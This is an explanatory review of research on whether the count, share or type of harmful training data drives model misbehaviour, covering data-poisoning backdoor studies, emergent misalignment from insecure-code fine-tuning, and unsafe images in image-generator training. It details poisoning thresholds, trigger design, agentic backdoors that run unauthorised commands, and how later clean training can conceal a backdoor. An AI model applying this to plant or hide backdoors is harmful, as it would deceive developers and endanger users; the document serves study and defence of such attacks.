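# How the Amount and the Type of Harmful Data Affect AI Model Behaviour

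## What amount and type mean, and how a model learns from text

Language models and image generators learn from collections of text and pictures too large for anyone to read through. Some of that material is harmful, such as abusive forum posts, instructions for making weapons, dangerous medical advice, propaganda, and documents that an attacker has planted. A language model can be exposed to harmful material at several points. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict general text. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small, chosen dataset. A finished assistant may also fetch documents while it answers a question, which is called retrieval, and those documents can be harmful too.

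Researchers disagree about whether the amount of harmful data or its type better predicts how badly a model will behave. The answer matters most to people who filter training data, which means removing whatever a classifier or a word list flags. Every filter misses some harmful text and removes some useful text. If the share of harmful text matters, a developer can make up for the misses by adding clean data, which is training material that does not carry the unwanted behaviour. If the absolute number matters, adding clean data doesn't help, and a few hundred missed documents may be enough to cause the behaviour. If a few types of text cause most of the harm, the developer would do better to focus on finding those types, even if they are rare.

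Careful experiments have reached different conclusions about whether the number or the share of harmful examples matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents could implant a hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes, regardless of the amount of clean data. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of unsafe images in the training data, rather than their number, determined how often an image generator produced unsafe pictures. Both findings can be right because the two teams varied different things and measured different behaviours.

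### Senses of amount

Take a dataset of N items, of which U are harmful. U is the count. The proportion, p, is U divided by N, so

U = N × p.

The number of harmful items in a dataset, their proportion and the dataset's total size are linked, so changing one always changes at least one of the others. An experimenter who adds harmful items raises both the count and the proportion, and cannot tell which of them affected the model. Friedrich and colleagues separated the two by comparing a full dataset with two smaller ones. The full dataset held 7.94 million images, of which 96,000, or 1.2%, were unsafe. A random subset of one million images kept the proportion at 1.2% and cut the count to about 12,000. Another set of one million images included all 96,000 unsafe ones, which kept the count the same and raised the proportion to 9.6%.

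Exposure is a further quantity: the total number of times the model trains on harmful examples, repeats included. Training proceeds in steps, and each step uses a batch of examples. With S steps and B examples per batch, exposure averages

S × B × p,

and the size of the dataset drops out. Each of the main models in *No Safe Dose* trained for 100,000 steps on batches of 256, which makes 25.6 million viewings of an image. With the full dataset, each image came up about three times and the model trained on unsafe images roughly 310,000 times. With the same 96,000 unsafe images in a set of one million, each came up about 26 times, for a total near 2.5 million. The count was identical and the exposure eight times as large. So when the number of steps is fixed, proportion and exposure rise together, and an effect of one can pass for an effect of the other. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge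 this, and trained an extra model at 0.6% for twice as many steps in order to double the exposure while leaving the proportion alone.

Duplicates also complicate the count. To reach 5% and 9.6% at full scale, the same team copied unsafe images they already had. U rose to 412,000 and 829,000, but the number of different unsafe images stayed at 96,000.

When a model goes through its data only once, as in the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues, the count of harmful examples equals the model's exposure to them. Adding clean data then lowers the proportion of harmful examples but changes neither count nor exposure. This is a large part of why results from the two kinds of experiment are hard to compare.

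Harmful examples can also be spread out or bunched together during training. Souly and colleagues tested this with poisoned examples, which experimenters plant to induce an unwanted behaviour. In some runs, poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of a batch, and the team inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth. In others, the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, at the end, or shuffled throughout. When the batches were denser, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the behaviour. The team guesses that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned examples, and a dense batch uses up many examples in one step.

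### Senses of type

The most familiar sense of "type" is the harm category, meaning the subject of the material. Friedrich and colleagues sorted their unsafe images into nine categories, including nudity, weapons or drugs, self-harm and cruelty to animals. Filters and content policies mostly use lists like this.

Text on the same subject can differ in how openly harmful it is. A word list will catch a post full of slurs, but not advice that a kayaker heading for white water can go without a helmet or life jacket. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives this example, which comes from an earlier fine-tuning dataset.

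Text also implies something about the speaker. Betley and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples, in this case programming answers with undisclosed security holes. The same code did not have this effect when the user in each example had explicitly asked for insecure code, say for teaching. They hypothesise that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its messages.

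Finally, some harmful material contains a trigger, a particular cue such as an odd phrase. Training on this material can teach a model a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is in the input. Researchers call this a backdoor.

These properties vary independently, so "type" is an imprecise term in practice. A study comparing toxic forum posts with bad medical advice changes the category, the openness and the implied speaker at once. If the two datasets have different effects, the comparison alone cannot show which property was responsible.

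### Senses of harmful behaviour

The outcome also needs a careful definition, because experiments measure different things. Some test knowledge, such as whether a model can supply a dangerous laboratory method. Others test willingness, meaning whether the model helps when a user asks for something harmful. Still others look for unprompted harmful behaviour, such as malicious answers to innocent questions, or for behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

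A model can do badly on one of these and well on another. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The compliant models did not become broadly malicious, while the insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests but gave malicious answers elsewhere. Similarly, filtering the training data could remove a model's dangerous knowledge without changing its willingness to comply with harmful requests, and whether that counts as success depends on what the developer was worried about.

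The stage of training also limits what researchers can measure. A base model continues harmful text with more harmful text because it has not yet been trained to refuse. During pretraining, Souly and colleagues therefore could not test a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They instead tested backdoors that make the model produce gibberish or switch from English to German, since these behaviours stand out even in a base model.

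### One step of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Write P for the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text (a capital, to keep it apart from the proportion p). The loss at that position is

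−log P,

which is near zero when P is near 1 and grows without limit as P approaches 0. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent: it works out how the loss would change with each logit and nudges the model the other way. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) gives the formula. The gradient on the actual token's logit is P − 1, and the gradient on any other token's logit is simply that token's own probability.

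Suppose the text reads "The quick brown fox jumps", and a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens has reached "fox". It gives "jumps" a probability of only 0.01. Here is one step, with a learning rate of 1 and with the logits adjusted directly:

| Token | Probability before | Gradient on logit | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jumps | 0.010 | −0.99 | +0.99 | 0.043 |
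| runs | 0.500 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.481 |
| sleeps | 0.490 | +0.49 | −0.49 | 0.476 |

The probability of "jumps" has more than quadrupled, and the loss has fallen from 4.61 to 3.15. The change is this large because the model did not expect the token; it learns almost nothing from tokens it already expects. If it had given "jumps" a probability of 0.99, the gradient would have been −0.01, and the same step would have raised that probability only to about 0.9901.

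Real training instead adjusts the network's weights, which produce the logits, in much smaller steps. All text passes through the same weights, so a step on one passage also shifts the model's predictions for others. The formula does not predict how far the shift will spread or in what direction, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

A count of harmful documents treats them all alike, but a document that the model already predicts well will barely change the model, so the thousandth variation on a stock insult probably teaches it less than the first. The loss also has no term for whether the text is true or decent. The same slur produces a gradient by the same formula in a recruiting pamphlet and in a history book that quotes the pamphlet. The text before the slur differs, though, and P is always the probability of a token given its context. A backdoor exploits this dependence on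 context. Poisoned examples raise the probability of the unwanted continuation after the trigger, and clean examples keep it low everywhere else.

### Text that a model reads without imitating

Pretraining normally computes the loss on every token, while fine-tuning an assistant usually leaves some out. The fine-tuning examples are conversations, and developers commonly mask the user's side, setting its loss to zero so that the model is trained to predict only the assistant's replies. The masked words still affect what the model learns, because it uses them as context when predicting each token of a reply.

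The position of harmful text within an example therefore matters. Souly and colleagues included harmful questions followed by refusals in their fine-tuning data. If the question is masked, such an example trains the model to refuse, but a crude filter would still flag it as harmful and a crude count of harmful examples would include it.

Masking is a convention that not everyone follows strictly. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, noted that some commercial fine-tuning services let customers give the prompt a small weight in the loss. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports better results from a low-to-moderate prompt weight than from a weight of zero. With any weight above zero, the model also learns, to some extent, to imitate its users, including their harmful requests.

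In retrieval, software places a fetched document in the model's input, and the model computes its answer without any loss, gradient or change to its weights. A harmful document can still change the answer, and the effect can depend heavily on how the document is presented. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful answers in a Gemini model's input either as examples of an assistant's replies or as documents to consult. The share of misaligned answers to a broad set of test questions was about 30 percentage points higher with the examples than with the documents, but several other models showed no gap.

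### How researchers score misalignment

Researchers usually measure unprompted harm by the misalignment rate, which is the share of a model's answers that count as misaligned. Betley and colleagues asked each model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a judge model tends to mark garbled text as misaligned. Without the coherence threshold, the rate would therefore rise even when training had only made the model less fluent.

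Misalignment rates from different papers are not directly comparable, because each depends on the questions, the judge and the cut-offs. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical answers under different judge settings and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but peculiar data, including unpopular aesthetic preferences, and still measured a rate of 5.88%, so a rate of a few per cent is weak evidence that harmful content had any effect. Papers also treat incoherent answers differently. Liu and colleagues include them in the total as not misaligned, whereas Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, leave them out. If 40 answers in 100 are incoherent and 12 of the others are misaligned, the first method gives 12% and the second 20%.

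A single rate can also miss a change in a particular behaviour. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception and discrimination, in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. On average, the models fine-tuned on insecure code scored 0.00 on the standard eight questions but showed a clear rise in discrimination. The rate on those questions still correlated fairly well (0.84) with the overall size of the change in behaviour.

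Comparisons within one study are more reliable. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested a training method that lowers the misalignment rate. Moving the judge's cut-off from 20 to 40 changed the measured reduction from 1.6 points to 6.7, but the direction of the effect held in at least 96% of the runs at every cut-off. Friedrich and colleagues used four image classifiers, and the share of pictures classed as unsafe differed about twofold between them. With all four, however, the rate was lowest for the model trained without unsafe images and rose as the proportion of unsafe training images increased from 1.2% to 5%.

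## The 250-document poisoning experiment

Researchers who studied poisoned pretraining data used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) set the figure at 0.1%, although its simplest attack, which makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger, still worked at 0.001%. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, poisoning gets harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use 20 tokens for every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers in a network). Under that rule, a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of them would have to add 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of about 1,700 tokens each.

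The 2024 experiments could not test this assumption. Souly and colleagues point out that those experiments trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so a fixed percentage of poisoned data was also a fixed amount.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) found signs that larger models are easier to poison. They fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which at most 2% were harmful. One set taught compliance with harmful requests, another taught hostility to a politician, and a third taught the model to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Larger models generally learned the first two behaviours more strongly from the same data. The trend for insecure code was in the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and in one model family, Gemma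 2, the larger versions seemed to learn less. Every dataset was the same size, so this work doesn't separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from the effect of their share either. But it suggests that a large model might learn enough from each harmful example to offset the extra clean data it sees.

### Pretraining with 100, 250 and 500 documents

In October 2025 Souly and colleagues tested the percentage assumption directly. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount, to vary the amount of clean data while keeping model size fixed. They trained each of the eight resulting combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 documents planted at random points in the data, using three random seeds for each amount,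 which produced 72 models.

A planted document started as ordinary text, which gave way to the trigger and then to random tokens. The team measured the resulting gibberish in a model's output by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

perplexity = exp(average of −log P).

Here P is the probability of each token in the model's output. If a model picked evenly among 50 tokens at every position, P would always be 0.02 and the perplexity would be 50. Fluent text has low perplexity because most words are fairly predictable from the words before them. The researchers had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and calculated the difference in perplexity. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack because the text had visibly broken down by that point.

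With 100 planted documents the backdoor failed in models of every size. With 250 it worked in all of them. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens,

and 420,000 out of 260 billion is 0.00016%. The table sets this share beside the approximate rise in perplexity late in training, which comes from charts published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

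| Parameters | Training tokens | Share held by 250 planted documents | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The planted share falls about 22-fold from the top row to the bottom, but the effect does not weaken. The smallest model had by far the highest share and the weakest backdoor. With 500 documents, the four model sizes had similar rises of roughly 355 to 460, so doubling the count from 250 added little.

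The timing also fits a threshold in the number of documents. With 250 planted documents, the three larger models began to produce gibberish about 45% to 60% of the way through training. With 500, all four models began at about 20% to 25%. In both cases, the models had trained on between 100 and 150 planted documents by then, except that the smallest model had trained on nearly 190 in the 250-document runs. The runs with 100 documents probably stopped just short of the threshold. The figure of 250 is not exact, because the team tested nothing between 100 and 250.

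In the main runs, larger models also trained on more clean data, so their ability to learn from fewer examples could have cancelled out a real dilution effect. The runs with half and twice the data are a better test because they change the amount of clean data without changing model size. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after roughly 150 to 250 planted documents in all three datasets, despite a fourfold difference in clean text. That is good evidence against strong dilution, but only over that range and only for the two smaller models. For the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the advantage that Bowen and colleagues found for larger models may explain part of why the number of planted documents needed stayed about the same.

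Souly and colleagues do not establish why clean text dilutes the backdoor so little. A plausible reason is that the trigger almost never occurs in clean text, so training on clean documents only indirectly affects how the model responds to the trigger.

### Poison rate and batch density

Pretraining from scratch is expensive, so the researchers ran further tests on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers released saved copies from many points in its training. They resumed pretraining from the halfway point and planted a different behaviour, a switch from English to German after the trigger. This is a more specific change than a collapse into gibberish, because the output stays fluent. They measured success as the share of triggered prompts on which the model switched.

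The researchers varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% over 300 training steps. At the lowest rate, a model has to process about 50 times as much text as at the highest to get through the same number of poisoned examples. The attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. Earlier training on clean data also made little difference. The researchers took copies of Pythia saved 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into pretraining and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples. The attack reached a high success rate on all three copies after four of these batches.

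Batch density was the exception. Each batch held 1,024 examples, so a density of 10% meant about 100 poisoned examples per step and 50% about 500. Denser batches only slightly reduced the number of steps the model needed, so it needed more poisoned examples in total. This makes sense if the examples in a batch are largely redundant. The model computes their gradients from the same weights and makes a single update, whereas examples in successive batches can each build on the last update. The number of clean batches between poisoned ones mattered little.

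So the number of poisoned examples may matter partly because it approximates the number of updates that include one. When a few hundred documents are scattered through a long pretraining run, most fall in separate batches, so the two numbers are nearly equal. How batching affects poisoning isn't settled, however. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which found that clean data could even strengthen a backdoor, reports that 500 poisoned examples had no effect at batch sizes of 16 to 64 but sometimes worked at 128 and 256.

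### Fine-tuning with more clean data

Souly and colleagues then tested a behaviour closer to safety researchers' concerns. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger and refuse those that didn't. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success.

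It did have some effect, which the team estimated by fitting a formula to the results. With N examples in total and U of them poisoned,

success rate = 0.86 × N^(−z), where z = 0.86^U.

As U rises, z shrinks towards zero, N^(−z) approaches 1, and the size of the dataset stops mattering. By this formula, a success rate of 80% requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 (3%) and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000 (0.03%). The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so the exact form deserves little weight. Their formula for the Pythia runs does not include N.

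They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made a much clearer difference. In the 1,000-example dataset, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. The "near-constant" number in the paper's title therefore holds across different amounts of clean data, but still depends on how a developer trains the model.

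### Clean training after the poison

Training on clean data after the poison can weaken or remove a backdoor, but mixing clean data in with the poison gives little protection. Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The German switch gradually became less reliable, at a speed that depended on how dense and how frequent the poisoned batches had been, even though every version had started near 100% reliability. With only three mixtures to compare, they did not try to say which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

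Some poisoned models also reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which could reveal the backdoor. Further clean training would help an attacker hide it, because the training quickly removed most of these false reactions while the response to the real trigger faded slowly.

In the Llama experiments, order mattered more. When all the poisoned examples came first and 100,000 clean ones followed, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. Training that directly countered the unwanted behaviour took far fewer examples. Fine-tuning the poisoned GPT-3.5 models on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers was enough to reduce the language switch considerably. Similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia.

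The effect of a given amount of clean data therefore depends on whether it is mixed with the poisoned examples or comes after them, because each new poisoned example can renew the behaviour. In an ordinary pretraining run, planted documents would appear throughout, and post-training on different data would follow. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through realistic post-training. Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive that stage was mixed. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, the gibberish backdoor survived post-training, but a backdoor for compliance with harmful requests did not.

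### Replications and harder behaviours

The closest replication in fine-tuning supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, a model that acts through tools as well as writing text, to take a hidden extra action when a trigger was present. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of poisoned and clean examples separately. The agent never learned the behaviour from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data, but it commonly did from about 1,000. How often it learned the behaviour showed no steady trend as the poisoned share increased.

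Their threshold is far above the few dozen examples that worked for Llama, so the number needed for one behaviour and one recipe does not reliably predict the number needed for another. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had final success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

In these runs, the number of poisoned examples predicted whether a model learned the backdoor behaviour, but the ratio of poisoned to clean examples predicted whether the behaviour appeared only with the trigger. Of the 36 successfully poisoned models with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, only 5 misbehaved on more than 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with 20 of the 27 with mostly poisoned examples. The clean examples had evidently taught the models not to misbehave when the trigger was absent.

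The evidence from pretraining gives less support to the idea that the number of documents needed is constant. Souly and colleagues had left open whether more complex behaviours need more data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent run an unauthorised command. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, post-trained each on clean data, and counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. The success rate was 0% at all three sizes with 250 planted documents, and at most 1.4% with 2,500.

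Even with 50,000 documents, the final rates were inconsistent, at 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and at a higher dose the largest model's results ranged from 3.8% to 20% across three seeds, so much of this variation could be noise. It is also unclear why 250 documents failed. The behaviour is harder to produce than gibberish, and these models had also gone through post-training before the test, so either difference could be responsible.

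Hu and colleagues add evidence that larger models learn more from the same poison. When planted text made up 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the more effective of two triggers had a success rate of 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The corpus was the same size for all three models, so neither the amount nor the share of planted text can explain the increase.

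These results support the caution in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) that making models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish does not prove that 250 documents can install a complex behaviour in a frontier model. Anthropic also described larger models and more complex behaviours as open questions when it announced the original study.

### What a count leaves out

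Souly and colleagues tested three behaviours, each tied to a trigger, and used similar poisoned examples within each experiment. Their work can therefore show that count matters more than share, but not that it matters more than type. Later experiments suggest that type matters a great deal. Hu and colleagues compared two styles of planted document at the same 0.1% share. In the largest model, with the more effective trigger, one style had a success rate of 92.7% and the other 3.2%. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the trigger, the target behaviour and the number of poisoned examples fixed in fine-tuning, yet success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used. Most experiments report an average over randomly chosen examples, which can hide differences of this size.

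Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, so their count covers only documents that reach the model. Text on the open web first has to get through crawling and filtering. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate how much planted text survives those steps, and concluded that public comment sections are a feasible route into pretraining data.

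*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) may help explain why such small poisoned shares can work. It analyses how strong a trigger must be in a simple classifier when the poisoned proportion p is small. If the classifier can only reweight features it already has, the required strength grows in proportion to p^(−1/2). If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the strength grows only as p^(−1/4), so cutting the poisoned share 100-fold requires a trigger about 3 times as strong instead of 10 times. Experiments on small image datasets showed the same advantage for networks that learn features. The theory makes the result of Souly and colleagues less surprising, but it doesn't show that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough, because the required trigger strength still depends on the poisoned share.

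The share matters more clearly when the harm has no trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a proportion p of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law,

increase ≈ C × p^a,

where C and a varied with the model's size and the stage of training. There was no sign of a fixed number of documents at which the damage suddenly appeared. Corrupted and clean text affect the same predictions in this setting, so more clean text can offset the damage. The same competition may explain why proportion mattered in the image experiment by Friedrich and colleagues, which had no trigger.

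## Unsafe images in the training of an image generator

Friedrich and colleagues wanted to measure how much unsafe training images contribute to the unsafe pictures a generator produces. Image generators seem to be getting less safe. When the team gave the same prompts to 17 open models released from October 2022 to early 2026, the share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points per year of release. But the developers had built those models differently and often kept their data private, so the team couldn't tell from this comparison how much the data contributed.

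The team therefore trained the same model design, PRX, many times and changed only the data. PRX has a text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, and a 1.2-billion-parameter network, which turns random noise into a picture that fits those numbers. Training updated only the network. The training images came from other generators, mainly FLUX and Midjourney, and a classifier named LlavaGuard labelled each one safe or unsafe.

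Each finished model then generated 10,000 images, which LlavaGuard also judged. Of the prompts, 1,000 were safe and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning that they were designed to elicit an unsafe image, with 1,000 for each of the nine harm categories. The overall rates of unsafe images below are therefore far higher than an ordinary mix of users would see.

### Seven training sets

The seven main training sets let the team vary the proportion of unsafe images, their count and the size of the dataset.

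| Training set | Total images | Unsafe proportion | Unsafe images | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, unsafe images removed | 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| Full, as collected | 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| Full, unsafe images copied | 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| Full, unsafe images copied more often | 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| Random million | 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
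| Random hundred thousand | 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| Million with every unsafe image | 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Among the four large sets, unsafe output rises with the proportion and then levels off. The team fitted a curve to all seven results, with p in per cent:

unsafe output = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16).

The curve levels off at about 27% and gets halfway there when 1.2% of the training images are unsafe, which is the proportion in the unfiltered data. Partially cleaning a dataset with many unsafe images therefore does little to reduce unsafe output. Cutting the proportion from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by 0.9 percentage points, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowered it by 4.1 points.

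The number of unsafe images predicted the results poorly. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a training set of 8 million and 26.2% in a set of one million. Cutting the number from 96,000 to 12,100 while keeping their share at 1.2% made no significant difference (p = 0.145). A set of 8.64 million with 829,000 unsafe images had almost the same effect as a set of one million with 96,000. The exception was the smallest set, with 100,000 images, which led to a clearly higher rate of unsafe output than the other sets with 1.2% unsafe images. The team suspects that a lack of variety was the cause, since the model went through each image about 256 times.

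All seven models trained for 100,000 steps, so these comparisons cannot separate the effect of proportion from that of exposure. The extra model with 0.6% unsafe images can, because it trained for twice as long. Its unsafe output was 18.4% after 100,000 steps and 18.8% after 200,000, although its exposure had doubled. Doubling the proportion to 1.2% while keeping training at 100,000 steps raised unsafe output by 1.6 percentage points.

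This is decent evidence that extra exposure does little once training has settled, but weaker evidence that proportion matters more than exposure. After 200,000 steps, the 0.6% model had trained on unsafe images about as often as the 1.2% model had after 100,000. Their rates of unsafe output were 18.8% and 20.0%, each with a standard error of about 0.6 points, so chance could explain the gap. The 9.6% model's rate was 7 points higher than the 0.6% model's, but its exposure was also far higher. The team ran the longer training with only one seed and did not train a 0% model for 200,000 steps as a comparison. In a 0% model, unsafe output had fallen from 33.5% to 15.6% between steps 25,000 and 100,000, and any further decline after that could have hidden a small effect of exposure. Friedrich and colleagues accordingly claim only that proportion is what matters at a fixed training budget.

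Unsafe training images appear to reliably increase unsafe output. Across five training seeds, with five sets of generated pictures for each, unsafe output averaged 17.7% when no training images were unsafe and 21.8% when 1.2% were. Single measurements without unsafe training images ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, so differences of one or two percentage points between individual runs mean little. Tripling the size of the network barely changed either average.

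### Harm categories

The categories with the most unsafe images did not account for most of the increase in unsafe output, so unsafe images did not all have the same effect. The table gives each category's share of the 96,000 unsafe images and the percentage of all generated pictures that fell into that category.

| Category | Share of unsafe training images | Output at 0% | Change at 1.2% | Change at 9.6% |
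|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons or drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | +0.80 | +0.76 |
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | +1.83 | +2.36 |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | +0.49 | +2.13 |
| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | +0.81 | +1.49 |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | −0.12 | +0.64 |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6% | 1.00% | +0.35 | +0.99 |
| Disasters | 0.8% | 1.40% | −0.09 | +0.89 |
| Criminal planning | 0.7% | 0.36% | +0.04 | +0.17 |
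| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | −0.05 | +0.37 |

Weapons and drugs made up more than a third of the unsafe images but added only 0.8 of the 4.1 points at the natural proportion, while nudity added 1.8 points with fewer images. Across the seven training sets, output of nudity and sexual content correlated most strongly with the proportion of unsafe images, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for each. Output of hate and self-harm content showed no significant relationship with that proportion.

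Friedrich and colleagues explain this by the kind of knowledge each category requires. A model has to train on images of naked bodies to draw them well. Whether a scene humiliates someone depends more on context, which the model may get from the text encoder regardless of its training images. They recommend that developers filter the visually concrete categories most strictly and use other methods for the rest.

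The explanation fits nudity well but weapons badly, since a gun is as concrete as a body. Perhaps a model can learn most of what it needs to draw weapons from safe images. The 0% model already produced many weapon images. The rate reached 3.7% with the natural data and stayed there when the team added more copies.

The low figure for self-harm is also hard to interpret. A share of 0.2% is only about 190 images. The team copied images in equal numbers from every category, so the 9.6% set had roughly 80,000 self-harm images, or over 400 copies of each original, with no added variety. The data therefore show that a category's share predicts its effect poorly, but they can't be used to rank the categories by harm per image, because that would require equal numbers of different images from each.

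### Unsafe pictures without unsafe training images

The increase came entirely from the adversarial prompts. Unsafe output on those prompts rose from 18.3% with no unsafe training images to 22.8%, 28.2% and 29.2% as the proportion of unsafe images increased. On the 1,000 safe prompts it stayed near 1%, with 12 unsafe pictures from the 0% model and 5 from the 9.6% model. Unsafe training images made the model better at drawing the unsafe pictures users were trying to get, but there was no sign that it drew more of them in response to safe prompts. A sample of 1,000 safe prompts is too small to detect a change of a few tenths of a percentage point.

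It is harder to explain why 16.6% of outputs were still unsafe when the training data contained no images flagged as unsafe. The filter, LlavaGuard, must have missed some unsafe images. But keeping only images that four different classifiers all labelled safe removed another 14.7% of the dataset and lowered the rate only to 13.6%. The use of artificial images does not explain the rate either, because a model trained on 1.5 million filtered images from the web had a rate of 23.1%.

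Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the network can compose unsafe pictures from individually safe parts. For example, a model that has learned to draw people, knives and red liquid can presumably combine them. The outcome also varies between runs of the same prompt. When the team ran 256 prompts through the 0% model 16 times each, 40% of the prompts produced an unsafe picture on some runs but not others, and only 2% did so every time.

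Changing the text encoder reduced unsafe output more than removing the unsafe images did. With SafeCLIP, an encoder trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, unsafe output was 9.6% when the training data contained no unsafe images and 13.0% when it contained the natural proportion. Part of the reduction came from switching to the CLIP family of encoders, since ordinary CLIP gave 14.7% and 18.5%. SafeCLIP with unfiltered data still produced less unsafe output than the standard encoder with filtered data.

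Fine-tuning undid much of the benefit of filtering. The team fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive images, all safe according to the four classifiers. Unsafe output rose for every model, from 16.6% to 25.3% for the 0% model and from 26.4% to 32.2% for the 9.6% model. The 0% model, which had never trained on a flagged image, was now less safe than the 1.2% model had been before fine-tuning. The team suspects that fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic in general, and therefore better at producing unsafe images too.

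Other image generators show a similar weakness. *SPQR* (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning undermined several methods for making a trained generator forget unsafe concepts. Fine-tuning may have revived concepts those generators had learned earlier. That can't fully explain the weakness in the 0% model, which had learned almost no unsafe concepts that could be revived.

### Competing examples in the same context

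Friedrich and colleagues argue that the proportion of unsafe images is what matters because a model learns to match the distribution of its training data. The language models of Souly and colleagues also learned to match their data, but the number of poisoned documents affected them far more than the proportion. The difference probably depends on whether the clean data contains examples that compete with the harmful ones in the same context, though neither paper tests this inference.

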